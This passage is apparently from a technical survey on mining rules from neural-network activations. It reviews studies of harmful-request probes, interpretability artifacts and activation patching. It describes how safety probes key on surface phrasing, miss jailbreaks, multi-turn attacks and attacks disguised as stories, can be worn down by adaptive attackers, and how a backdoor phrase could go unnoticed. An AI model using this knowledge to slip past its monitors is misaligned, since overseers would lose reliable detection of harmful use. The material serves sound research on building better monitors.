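Testing a rule on inputs that the miner hasn't seen removes any advantage the rule got from fitting the sample by chance, and it bounds how often the rule fails. If the true failure rate is p, the rule passes n independent tests with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For n = 1,000 and p = 0.3%, this is about 5%. A rule that passes 1,000 tests therefore has a failure rate below 0.3%, at 95% confidence. Only inputs that satisfy the precondition count as tests. The first CLIP rule for misclassification had 11 such inputs, so even if it had been right about all of them, its failure rate could have been as high as 24%.

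The bound assumes that someone chose the rule before looking at the test data. Suppose a miner tests 10,000 candidates on 1,000 inputs each and keeps those that never fail. If every candidate had a failure rate of 0.3%, about 500 would pass. To keep the chance of any wrong acceptance at 5%, the miner can allow each candidate only a 0.05/10,000 chance of passing wrongly. Solving (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.000005 gives a failure-rate bound of p = 1.2%, about four times as loose as the bound for a single candidate. The looser bound is acceptable, but the correction works only if the miner counts every candidate it tried, including those it threw away.

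*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes this kind of selection in the automated design of probes at Google DeepMind. The researchers used AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and builds on the versions that score best, to produce and score about 2,500 probe designs. They believe that a large early improvement in the scores came from "climbing randomness", because some random starting points happen to suit the scoring data. The designs improved less on separate test data than on the scoring data.

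They also trained each probe design from 100 random starting points and kept the one with the lowest validation error. This reduced the error score on the test data by a median of only 0.003 compared with a typical starting point. Switching from the simplest design to the best one reduced it by 0.039.

Tools that mine program invariants have produced fewer false candidates, as Nimmer and Ernst found when they checked Daikon's candidates with ESC/Java. One likely reason is that Daikon tries conditions that make sense in a program, such as a list being sorted, whereas there is no prior reason to expect a threshold of −1.788 on one of CLIP's 263,168 activations to mean anything.

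More data of the same kind doesn't correct every false guess. Daikon would have made the same mistake about nulls in the stack after any number of runs that never pushed a null. Similarly, the 0.3% bound applies only to new inputs from the same source as the test inputs.

### When the labels follow appearances

The labels can also reflect a proxy for safety. Suppose the world model of the earlier robot arm, which had to lift a pan of wax before it overheated, receives infrared images. The people who label the robot's recordings see only ordinary images and mark a recording "safe" if the wax looks fine. Someone then trains a probe on the model's activations to predict these labels.

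One probe might read the temperature of the wax, while another predicts what a person would conclude from the ordinary picture. The two agree on all the data if people labeled every recording correctly, but the second fits the labels better if they sometimes made mistakes. The probes disagree when the wax is too hot but looks normal, which is when someone would need the first one. Held-out recordings don't help distinguish them if the same people labeled those recordings in the same way. The underlying problem is how to get a model's own knowledge out of it, which the Alignment Research Center calls "eliciting latent knowledge".

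People could resolve this for wax with a thermometer. The problem is harder when no one can independently measure the truth, for example when a model proposes a plan whose consequences people can't judge.

Gopinath and colleagues describe using Prophecy to mine rules whose postcondition is a feature of the input that people can understand, instead of the network's output. For a driving network, such a rule might be "if these neurons are on, there is a pedestrian in the picture". They suggest that these rules could link a network to high-level requirements. But a solver can't check what a picture shows, so the evidence has to come from labeled pictures. If most of the pedestrians in those pictures are on crossings, the neurons may be responding to the stripes instead of the pedestrians.

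### Harmful requests and how they are phrased

Probes that detect harmful requests to language models often rely on proxies of this kind. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained simple classifiers on the activations at the last token of each prompt, each to separate one collection of harmful requests from one collection of harmless ones. The classifiers were more than 98% accurate on held-out prompts from the same two collections.

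Results on other collections were far worse. One probe for the language model Llama-3.1-8B was 99.5% accurate on prompts from its own sources but caught only 29% of the harmful requests in the HarmBench collection and 42% of those in AdvBench. A probe for the larger Gemma-3-27B, trained on different harmful questions, caught none of the HarmBench requests.

To find out what the probes had learned, Wang and colleagues had the language model GPT-4o make harmful prompts harmless while keeping their grammar and length. For example, "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes still flagged between 63% and 92% of these prompts, depending on the model and the training data. When GPT-4o reworded some of the harmless prompts so they no longer followed the original phrasing, the probes flagged between 0% and 17% of them. The probes also flagged 40% to 80% of harmless requests with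 alarming vocabulary, such as "How to kill a Python process".

Two other results fit this explanation. A classifier that only counted words and short sequences of words was usually more than 95% accurate when its test prompts came from the same collections as its training prompts. So vocabulary is enough to separate the collections, although this doesn't prove that the probes used it. Probes on the first layer, where a model has done little processing, were already 94% to 98% accurate.

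The models seem to contain a better concept of harm than the one the probes found. When Wang and colleagues asked three of them directly whether prompts were harmful, they answered correctly at least 96.5% of the time on each of four collections. That test used the original prompts, so it doesn't show how the models would have classified the altered ones.

The rule "if the Llama probe fires, the model refuses" would not apply to 71% of the HarmBench requests. If software enforced the rule, the model would probably also refuse to explain how to make bread.

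The training data may have been unusually narrow, since each probe used only two collections and at most 500 prompts from each. A probe trained on more varied data would have fewer shortcuts available.

### Holding out a whole dataset

*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) used 18 datasets totaling 105,000 prompts. The malicious prompts include direct requests for harmful content, jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training) and prompt injections (instructions hidden in material, such as an email, that a model processes for someone else). The usual test holds out some prompts from every dataset. Fomin also held out one entire dataset at a time and trained the probe on the others.

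The main measure is AUC, the probability that a probe gives a random malicious prompt a higher score than a random harmless one. Random guessing gives 0.5. On Llama-3.1-8B, AUC was 0.996 in the usual test and 0.912 with whole datasets held out. Across four models, the gap between the two ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 percentage points.

An AUC of 0.912 is still useful, so varied training data seems to help. But 0.912 is an average, and results differed widely between datasets. The Llama probe caught 99% of the attacks in InjecAgent, a set of prompt injections aimed at agents, but only 43% of the HarmBench requests. The probe for the small model Qwen-3.5-2B caught none of the InjecAgent attacks. No one could have predicted these failures from the usual test results alone.

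Part of the problem is that many of the datasets in such collections contain only malicious prompts or only harmless ones, so any clue to a prompt's dataset also reveals its label. The Enron dataset, for example, contains only harmless emails, so a probe could do well on it by recognising email formatting. A separate classifier identified a prompt's dataset with 96.6% accuracy from the features of a sparse autoencoder.

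Fomin therefore measured how much autoencoder features depend on particular datasets. A linear probe gives each feature a weight. If a feature's weight is 2 when the probe trains on every dataset and 0.4 when one is left out, it has kept 20% of its weight. The feature's "retention" is the lowest such share over all the datasets, and Fomin calls it a shortcut if its retention is below 50%. Among the 50 features with the largest weights, 14 were shortcuts on Llama-3.1-8B (28%) and 22 on Gemma-3-27B (44%). Different cut-offs give shares from 14% to 56%, so the exact figures are somewhat arbitrary. Still, a miner that took the most predictive features would often choose ones that depend on a single dataset.

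On Llama, removing all 14 shortcuts changed the probe's AUC by only 0.1 percentage points, apparently because other features carried the same information. Fomin doesn't claim that the shortcuts cause the gap. Removing the 16 directions that best identified the datasets lowered overall accuracy by 1.75 points. It improved detection by 21 points on one set of attacks but worsened it by 34 on another, which suggests that information about a prompt's source partly overlaps with information about whether it is malicious. Fomin tried seven standard remedies in all, and none closed the gap.

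A probe can also improve on unseen datasets without getting closer to the concept of harm. In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) follow the user's message with a short instruction to begin the answer by classifying the input as malicious or benign, and they read the probe at the end of that instruction. This raised AUC on held-out datasets by an average of 3.8 points for Llama-3.1-8B and 3.2 for Gemma-4-12B.

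They then replaced "malicious" and "benign" with "A" and "B", without explaining what the letters meant. The gains were almost the same, at 3.6 and 2.7 points. Adding an irrelevant fact about the ocean made no real difference on Llama but helped somewhat on Gemma. On a third model, Qwen3.5-9B, the probe was already very accurate and neither instruction helped much.

Most of the improvement in ranking therefore comes from asking the model to classify the input, whatever the classes are. Naming the real classes helped mainly at a strict threshold, where at most 1% of harmless prompts are allowed to set off an alarm. David and Fomin explicitly don't claim that the probe reads harmfulness.

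### Long prompts to Gemini

Prompt length can also cause a probe to make errors. Kramár and colleagues built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google language model. They trained most of the probes only on relatively short prompts, but Gemini accepts about a million tokens, enough for several codebases.

The simplest probe gives every token a score and takes the average. Suppose tokens in a harmful request score 4, all others score −1, and the probe fires when the average is above zero. If a prompt has 100 tokens and half belong to a harmful request, the average is 1.5 and the probe fires. If the same 50 tokens are in a prompt of a million tokens, the average is almost exactly −1 and the probe doesn't fire. The table shows how several designs performed in practice.

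| How the probe combines tokens | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Weighted average | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Highest score | 15.3% | 0.4% | 7.8% |
| Highest score, with 20 scores per token | 9.5% | 0.0% | 82.1% |
| Highest average over ten neighbouring tokens | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Weighted average, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |

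Taking the highest score prevents a long prompt from diluting the signal, but it brings back the problem of search, because among a million harmless tokens a few are likely to score high by chance. Giving each token 20 separate scores makes this more likely. Averaging over ten neighbouring tokens reduces false alarms, which then require several high scores close together. Kramár and colleagues chose this design for further experiments. Training on long prompts worked about as well but cost 22 times as much.

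Their findings informed the probes that Google now uses in Gemini. They also found that when the probe handled the clear cases and passed the most uncertain 8% to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the error was lower than for either alone, although the margins of error are wide.

The researchers could fix the problem with long prompts because they knew about it and could build tests for it. The chosen probe still missed 26% of attacks that developed over several turns of a conversation, and 42% of attacks that another Gemini model had disguised as stories. It may have missed some of these because they resemble legitimate security work. When Gemini 2.5 Flash classified the prompts itself, it missed 14% of the multi-turn attacks and 21% of the disguised ones, but it cost over 10,000 times as much to run as the probe.

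People can't build tests for changes they haven't anticipated. Similarly, on Qwen2-1.5B, the Safety Polytope failed against an attack left out of its training. An attacker who can keep adjusting inputs to get past an activation check may eventually succeed, and Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their methods don't significantly reduce the success of such adaptive attacks.

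## Candidates produced by the interpretability tool

A miner that works with features or circuits relies on an interpretability tool to find them. The tool can produce structure that the model doesn't use, so better data can't fix every misleading candidate.

This problem does not invalidate a formal proof. A feature in a sparse autoencoder is a formula such as ReLU(w · h + b), where h is the model's activation vector and w and b are fixed. A sound proof of a rule about the feature would therefore hold even if someone had picked w at random. But the rule might then have nothing to do with safety, and a similar rule might fail after the developer retrains the model.

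### Features from an untrained network

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on several open language models from the Pythia family, ranging in size from 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. They compared the trained models with versions whose weights were random numbers.

They scored the features with a common automatic test. A language model reads texts on which a feature is active and writes an explanation, such as "active on the names of months". A language model then sees texts with certain tokens marked and uses the explanation to judge whether the marks show where the feature is active. If its judgments are accurate, the feature counts as interpretable.

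On the largest model, features from the random versions scored about as well as features from the trained one, though the gap was wider on the smallest model. In a control that gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared, the scores were close to chance.

The control result may reflect structure already present in the input. Even in a network with random weights, the word "bomb" normally enters as the same vector every time. Suppose a layer's activations are x = Dz, where z is a long list, mostly zeros, of the words and simple patterns present in the text, and D is a matrix that packs the list into fewer dimensions. Multiplying by a random weight matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z. The list z is unchanged, so an autoencoder may be able to recover it from the output as well as from the input. In small simulations, Heap and colleagues found signs that random layers with ReLU preserve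 this structure and may even add to it. They leave open which effect explains the results on transformers.

In a random network, a miner could therefore find a feature that responds to "bomb" and propose the rule "if this feature is active, the prompt contains 'bomb'". The rule might be true, and useful to a filter that only needs to spot the word, but it would describe the text rather than anything the model had learned.

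Heap and colleagues did find a difference between trained and random models when they measured how widely each autoencoder feature's activity was spread over different tokens. In trained models the spread increased in later layers, as it should if features become more abstract, while features in random models mostly stayed tied to one or a few tokens. They also cite work on chess-playing transformers in which autoencoders found much more meaningful structure in trained models than in random ones. They object specifically to using a high interpretability score as evidence that a feature is part of a learned computation.

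### Different dictionaries for the same model

Running the tool twice on the same trained model can produce different features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two autoencoders on one layer of a Pythia model with the same data in the same order, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting weights.

Each autoencoder had 32,768 features, and an algorithm paired features from different autoencoders to maximize their average similarity. Every feature has one direction that the autoencoder uses to detect it and another that it adds when rebuilding the activation. Paulo and Belrose counted a feature as shared if both of its directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with the corresponding directions of the same partner. Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. Only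 42% of the features were shared. On the larger model Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 features per autoencoder, 30% were shared.

Training more autoencoders reduced the share of unmatched features slowly. With nine autoencoders, about 35% of the features in any one still had no match in the other eight. Some unmatched features were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its explanation scored 0.865 out of 1. The feature paired with it in another autoencoder, with a similarity of 0.10, responded to characters embedded in longer words. A miner using that second autoencoder might have no single feature for stating a rule about those citations.

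The overlap depends on how the autoencoders are designed and trained. Those trained with an older sparsity penalty shared more features, and earlier studies of such autoencoders on GPT-2 found that over 90% of features were shared. Longer training increased the overlap, and larger dictionaries reduced it. A shared seed can also increase the overlap, and Paulo and Belrose point to a study that matched features between neighbouring layers of Google's Gemma 2 models using autoencoders that all started from the same seed.

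*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) offers a partial defence by estimating how likely each feature is to reappear in an independently trained autoencoder. Features that reappear carry most of the information needed to reconstruct the activations and preserve the model's predictions. Unstable features have little effect individually and mostly respond to rare surface patterns in the text. A miner that kept only stable features would therefore lose little on average, but it might lose something important for safety, since a secret phrase that makes a model leak passwords would also be a rare surface pattern.

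Gerasimov and colleagues also built artificial data from known features. When a feature occupied several dimensions, different autoencoders recovered the same space but described it with different directions. For example, suppose a concept occupies a plane. One autoencoder describes it with the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and another uses the same pair rotated by 60°. Each direction has a similarity of 0.5 with its partner, so the 0.7 threshold would count none of them as shared.

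If we ignore the ReLU, the condition x ≤ 2 becomes 0.5u − 0.87v ≤ 2 in the second autoencoder's coordinates, u and v. The rule now involves two features instead of one, but it allows exactly the same activations. Rules that can combine several features, like the facets of the Safety Polytope, are therefore more likely than single-feature rules to survive a change of seed.

### Many explanations of one small network

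A circuit or an algorithm may not be unique either, even when researchers can search every possibility. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They tried every circuit and found 85 that gave the right answer on all the validation data.

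Méloux and colleagues then looked for ways to interpret each circuit's neurons as logic gates. Suppose a neuron outputs 0 when neither input is 1, 0.5 when only one is, and 1 when both are. With a threshold of 0.25 it acts as an OR gate, and with a threshold of 0.75 it acts as an AND gate. They found an average of 536 consistent interpretations per circuit, or about 45,500 in total, and most were incompatible with each other.

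They also started from an algorithm and looked for neurons that could hold its intermediate values. XOR, for instance, can be computed as "*a* or *b*, but not both" or as "*a* without *b*, or *b* without *a*". To test a match, they replaced an intermediate value in the algorithm with its value on another input, made the corresponding replacement in the network, and checked whether the two outputs agreed. Interchange accuracy is the share of these tests in which the outputs agree. They tried only two algorithms and found 159 matches with 100% interchange accuracy, including at least one for each algorithm.

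Larger networks made the problem worse. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several logic functions at once reduced the number of interpretations. In a bigger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 working circuits.

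These circuits had to match only on sample inputs, so a proof over a whole region of inputs might eliminate some. But in the logic network that Hadad and colleagues describe, even two circuits that match on every input share no components.

This affects mined invariants less than it affects explanations. The rules "above 0.25, at least one input is 1" and "above 0.75, both inputs are 1" are both true of the neuron in the example, although the neuron is an OR gate under one interpretation and an AND gate under the other. Problems arise when someone uses an interpretation to predict the effect of a change. For example, if an engineer disables one circuit to stop an unsafe behaviour, another circuit may still produce it.

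Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that an explanation may not need to be unique if it predicts and controls the network well enough. They compare this to classical mechanics, which has two formulations that describe the world differently but make the same predictions. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, are less willing to accept competing explanations. They cite two studies that proposed incompatible mechanisms for the same model, and suggest preferring explanations that are simple, predict new data and are hard to vary. An explanation is hard to vary if no small change would improve its fit by more than that change adds in complexity. Success on new data is the most useful of these criteria for choosing between mined rules because people can measure it directly.

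### Maps that do the computation themselves

Matching an algorithm to a network requires an alignment map, which translates activations into the algorithm's variables and back. Researchers usually allow only linear maps. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that without this limit, almost any algorithm for a task matches any network that solves it. The main assumptions are that at every layer, different inputs produce different activations, and every possible output has some activations that would produce it.

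Suppose a network's hidden value is 0.13, 0.52, 0.71 and 0.94 for the inputs 00, 01, 10 and 11, respectively. An alignment map can use a lookup table to translate these values into 0, 1, 1 and 0, which is the XOR of the inputs. To change this XOR variable from 0 to 1, the map inserts a hidden value that makes the network output 1. The network doesn't have to compute XOR, because the lookup table does.

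Sutter and colleagues tested this on Pythia models with sentences in which one of two people gives something to the other. After "Ann and Bob are at a shop, and Bob gives a drink to", the next word should be "Ann". The algorithm's single intermediate value records the order of the names. A powerful non-linear map gave almost 100% interchange accuracy even on models with random weights, which can't do the task. Linear maps came close to a perfect match only on a fully trained model.

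The theorem guarantees that a suitable map exists, but not that training will find it. In an experiment on smaller networks, one of the three algorithms tested never got much above 50%, even with a non-linear map, which Sutter and colleagues attribute to the map being too small. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that a map will work on new inputs. Testing on held-out inputs would expose a pure lookup table, but it isn't enough, because the figure of almost 100% already comes from held-out inputs.

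A rule stated through such a map could still be true, and a solver could prove it if the map were small enough to include in the problem, but the proof would be about the network and the map together. Similarly, a very flexible probe for harmful requests might compute harmfulness from the words that the activations preserve, even if the model does not.

Using only linear maps avoids this, but it assumes that models store information linearly, and Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that they sometimes don't. A reasonable compromise is to report the accuracy of maps of several sizes on both trained and random versions of the model. On the Pythia model with 410 million weights, simpler maps became sufficient as training progressed, which is better evidence of learned structure than a perfect score from the largest map.

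### Edits that act through a dormant pathway

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows how patching a direction in a model's activations can mislead researchers about what the model uses, even though they intervene on the activations directly and measure the effect on the output. In activation patching, researchers run the model on one input, save some of its activations, and insert them while the model processes another input. They can also patch a single direction and leave the rest of the activation vector unchanged.

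The toy network takes a number x, computes three hidden values (h₁, h₂, h₃) = (x, 0, x), and outputs 2h₂ + h₃, which equals x. The value h₁ has no effect on the output. The value h₂ is dormant, meaning that it is always 0 in normal use but would affect the output if it changed. In normal use, the output therefore depends only on h₃.

The hidden values are (5, 0, 5) for the input 5 and (1, 0, 1) for the input 1. Patching the direction (1, 1, 0) from the first input into the second splits the difference of 4 in h₁ equally between h₁ and h₂, which gives (3, 2, 1). The output is then 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, as if the input had been 5. The patch doesn't change h₃. It takes the difference from h₁, which has no effect on the output, and acts through h₂, which is normally dormant, yet it seems to have found where the network stores x.

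Makelov and colleagues looked for the same effect in GPT-2 Small, using sentences much like those about Ann and Bob. They patched information about the order of the names, which should make the model choose the wrong name. The table shows how far each patch moved the model's preference towards the wrong name and how often the model's answer changed. A move of 100% means that the model had no preference on average. The residual stream is the running total of layer outputs that later layers read.

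| Patch | Shift in preference | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| One feed-forward layer, all activations | −8% | 0.0% |
| One direction in that layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction, without its ineffective part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Residual stream, all activations | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| One direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction, without its ineffective part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

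Makelov and colleagues found that patching the whole feed-forward layer slightly helped the model, but patching one direction in it hurt the model a lot. Most of that effect disappeared when they removed the part of the direction that can't influence the layer's output. At least 2,304 of the layer's 3,072 dimensions have no effect on its output, so a direction can easily include such a part. The direction in the residual stream kept most of its effect, and they regard it as a genuine success.

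Some of the researchers who developed the method for finding these directions responded in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024). They argue that these effects reflect how networks represent information and should not be called illusions. They also test h₃, the direction that everyone agrees is correct in the toy network, by removing its ineffective part. The output falls from 5 to 1.8, so the correct direction fails the test.

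This calculation depends on the direction's length. Removing part of a direction shortens it, and Wu and colleagues leave it short. If we restore it to length 1, as the patching formula requires, the output is 5 again and h₃ passes. But the misleading direction then passes too, so the test doesn't distinguish the two in this network. Makelov and colleagues note that the distinction is artificial in the toy network, because rotating its hidden layer makes the two directions swap roles.

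The experiment on GPT-2 is stronger evidence, but the two sides interpret it differently. Wu and colleagues take the 4.2% accuracy as a failure to find any relevant structure. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several components share the task, so a shift of nearly half from one of them is significant even if the answer rarely changes. The low accuracy is a good reason not to rely on that direction, but it doesn't explain why one direction had a larger effect than the whole layer.

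If software enforces a constraint by editing a direction, the edit can work even through a dormant pathway, because the constraint only has to hold in the edited model. Using the direction to monitor the unedited model is riskier. In the toy network, an alarm that goes off when h₁ + h₂ exceeds 3 catches every output above 3. If further training made h₁ always 0, the network would still output x, but the alarm would never go off.

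### What controls can exclude

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from an experiment in which researchers showed pictures of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. A standard analysis found regions of the salmon's brain that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures, because it tested many locations without correcting for the number of tests. The paper recommends running interpretability tools on systems known to lack the mechanism in question. For example, a probe on the activations of BERT, an early language model, could predict better than chance whether sentences from film reviews were positive or negative, even when BERT's weights were random.

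Two simple controls help locate the source of such a result. The first shuffles the "safe" and "unsafe" labels at random and reruns the miner on the same activations. If the miner finds equally good rules, the original rules probably reflect the flexibility of the search. The second keeps the correct labels but uses a network with random weights, so any success must come from the inputs, the architecture or the tool. The BERT probe would probably pass the first control, since its accuracy on new sentences should fall to chance when the labels are shuffled. It fails the second because the activations of a random network still carry information about which words, such as "awful", are in the sentence.

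*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports that comparison with random networks eliminated some false discoveries by probes and substantially reduced other effects. Researchers can also randomise only one part of a network, or use a partly trained version, to find where and when a structure appears. However, a trained model's learned feature for the word "bomb" could pass all these controls and still detect requests for weapons poorly.

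Running the tool with several seeds can reveal candidates that depend on a particular seed, but not a bias that every run shares. For example, the single-word features in random networks might reappear with every seed. A candidate that doesn't reappear isn't necessarily an artifact, as the rotated plane shows.

A causal intervention can reveal that a probe reads information the model ignores, but the result can be wrong in either direction. The edit may change the output through a normally dormant pathway, or it may have no effect because other parts of the model compensate. Patching the whole component as well and checking that the edited activations stay within their normal range can help detect the first error. Editing several components together can help detect the second.

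Of these tests, only the one with planted features lets researchers check the tool against a known answer. In simulations by Heap and colleagues, autoencoders recovered the planted directions almost perfectly if they had enough features and the sparsity penalty was neither too weak nor too strong. A tool that fails this test is unlikely to be reliable on a real model. Passing it shows only that the tool works on data with the planted form. Results can differ for data with another form, as the multi-dimensional features showed.

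### After retraining or fine-tuning

Paulo and Belrose retrained autoencoders but kept the language model fixed, so their overlap figures don't measure how many rules would survive in a new version of the model.

Retraining the toy network from earlier sections could swap the two neurons in its first layer without changing the function it computes. The rule "if the first neuron is on and the second is off, the output is class 1" would then be false, because that activation pattern would now produce class 2. Matching the neurons of the two versions before transferring the rule would fix this, though real retraining usually changes much more than the order.

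Fine-tuning, which continues the training of an existing model, normally leaves the neurons in place but can break a rule in ways that are harder to notice. Suppose it subtracts 0.1 from the sum that goes into r, so that r = ReLU(0.5p − 0.2q − 0.1). All five original samples keep their class, so a test on them would still pass. But at (0.05, −0.05), p is 0.1 and q is 0, so r and s are both 0 and class 1 no longer wins. A solver could return this input as a counterexample to "p on and q off implies class 1".

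Rerunning the solver on an old rule often takes less compute than mining again, but it doesn't show whether the feature in the rule still represents the same thing. If fine-tuning moves the model's representation of weapons requests to a different direction, the old feature may stop activating on them. The rule "if this feature is active, the model refuses" could then remain true because the feature is never active. So the developer also has to check, on freshly labeled prompts, how many weapons requests still activate it.
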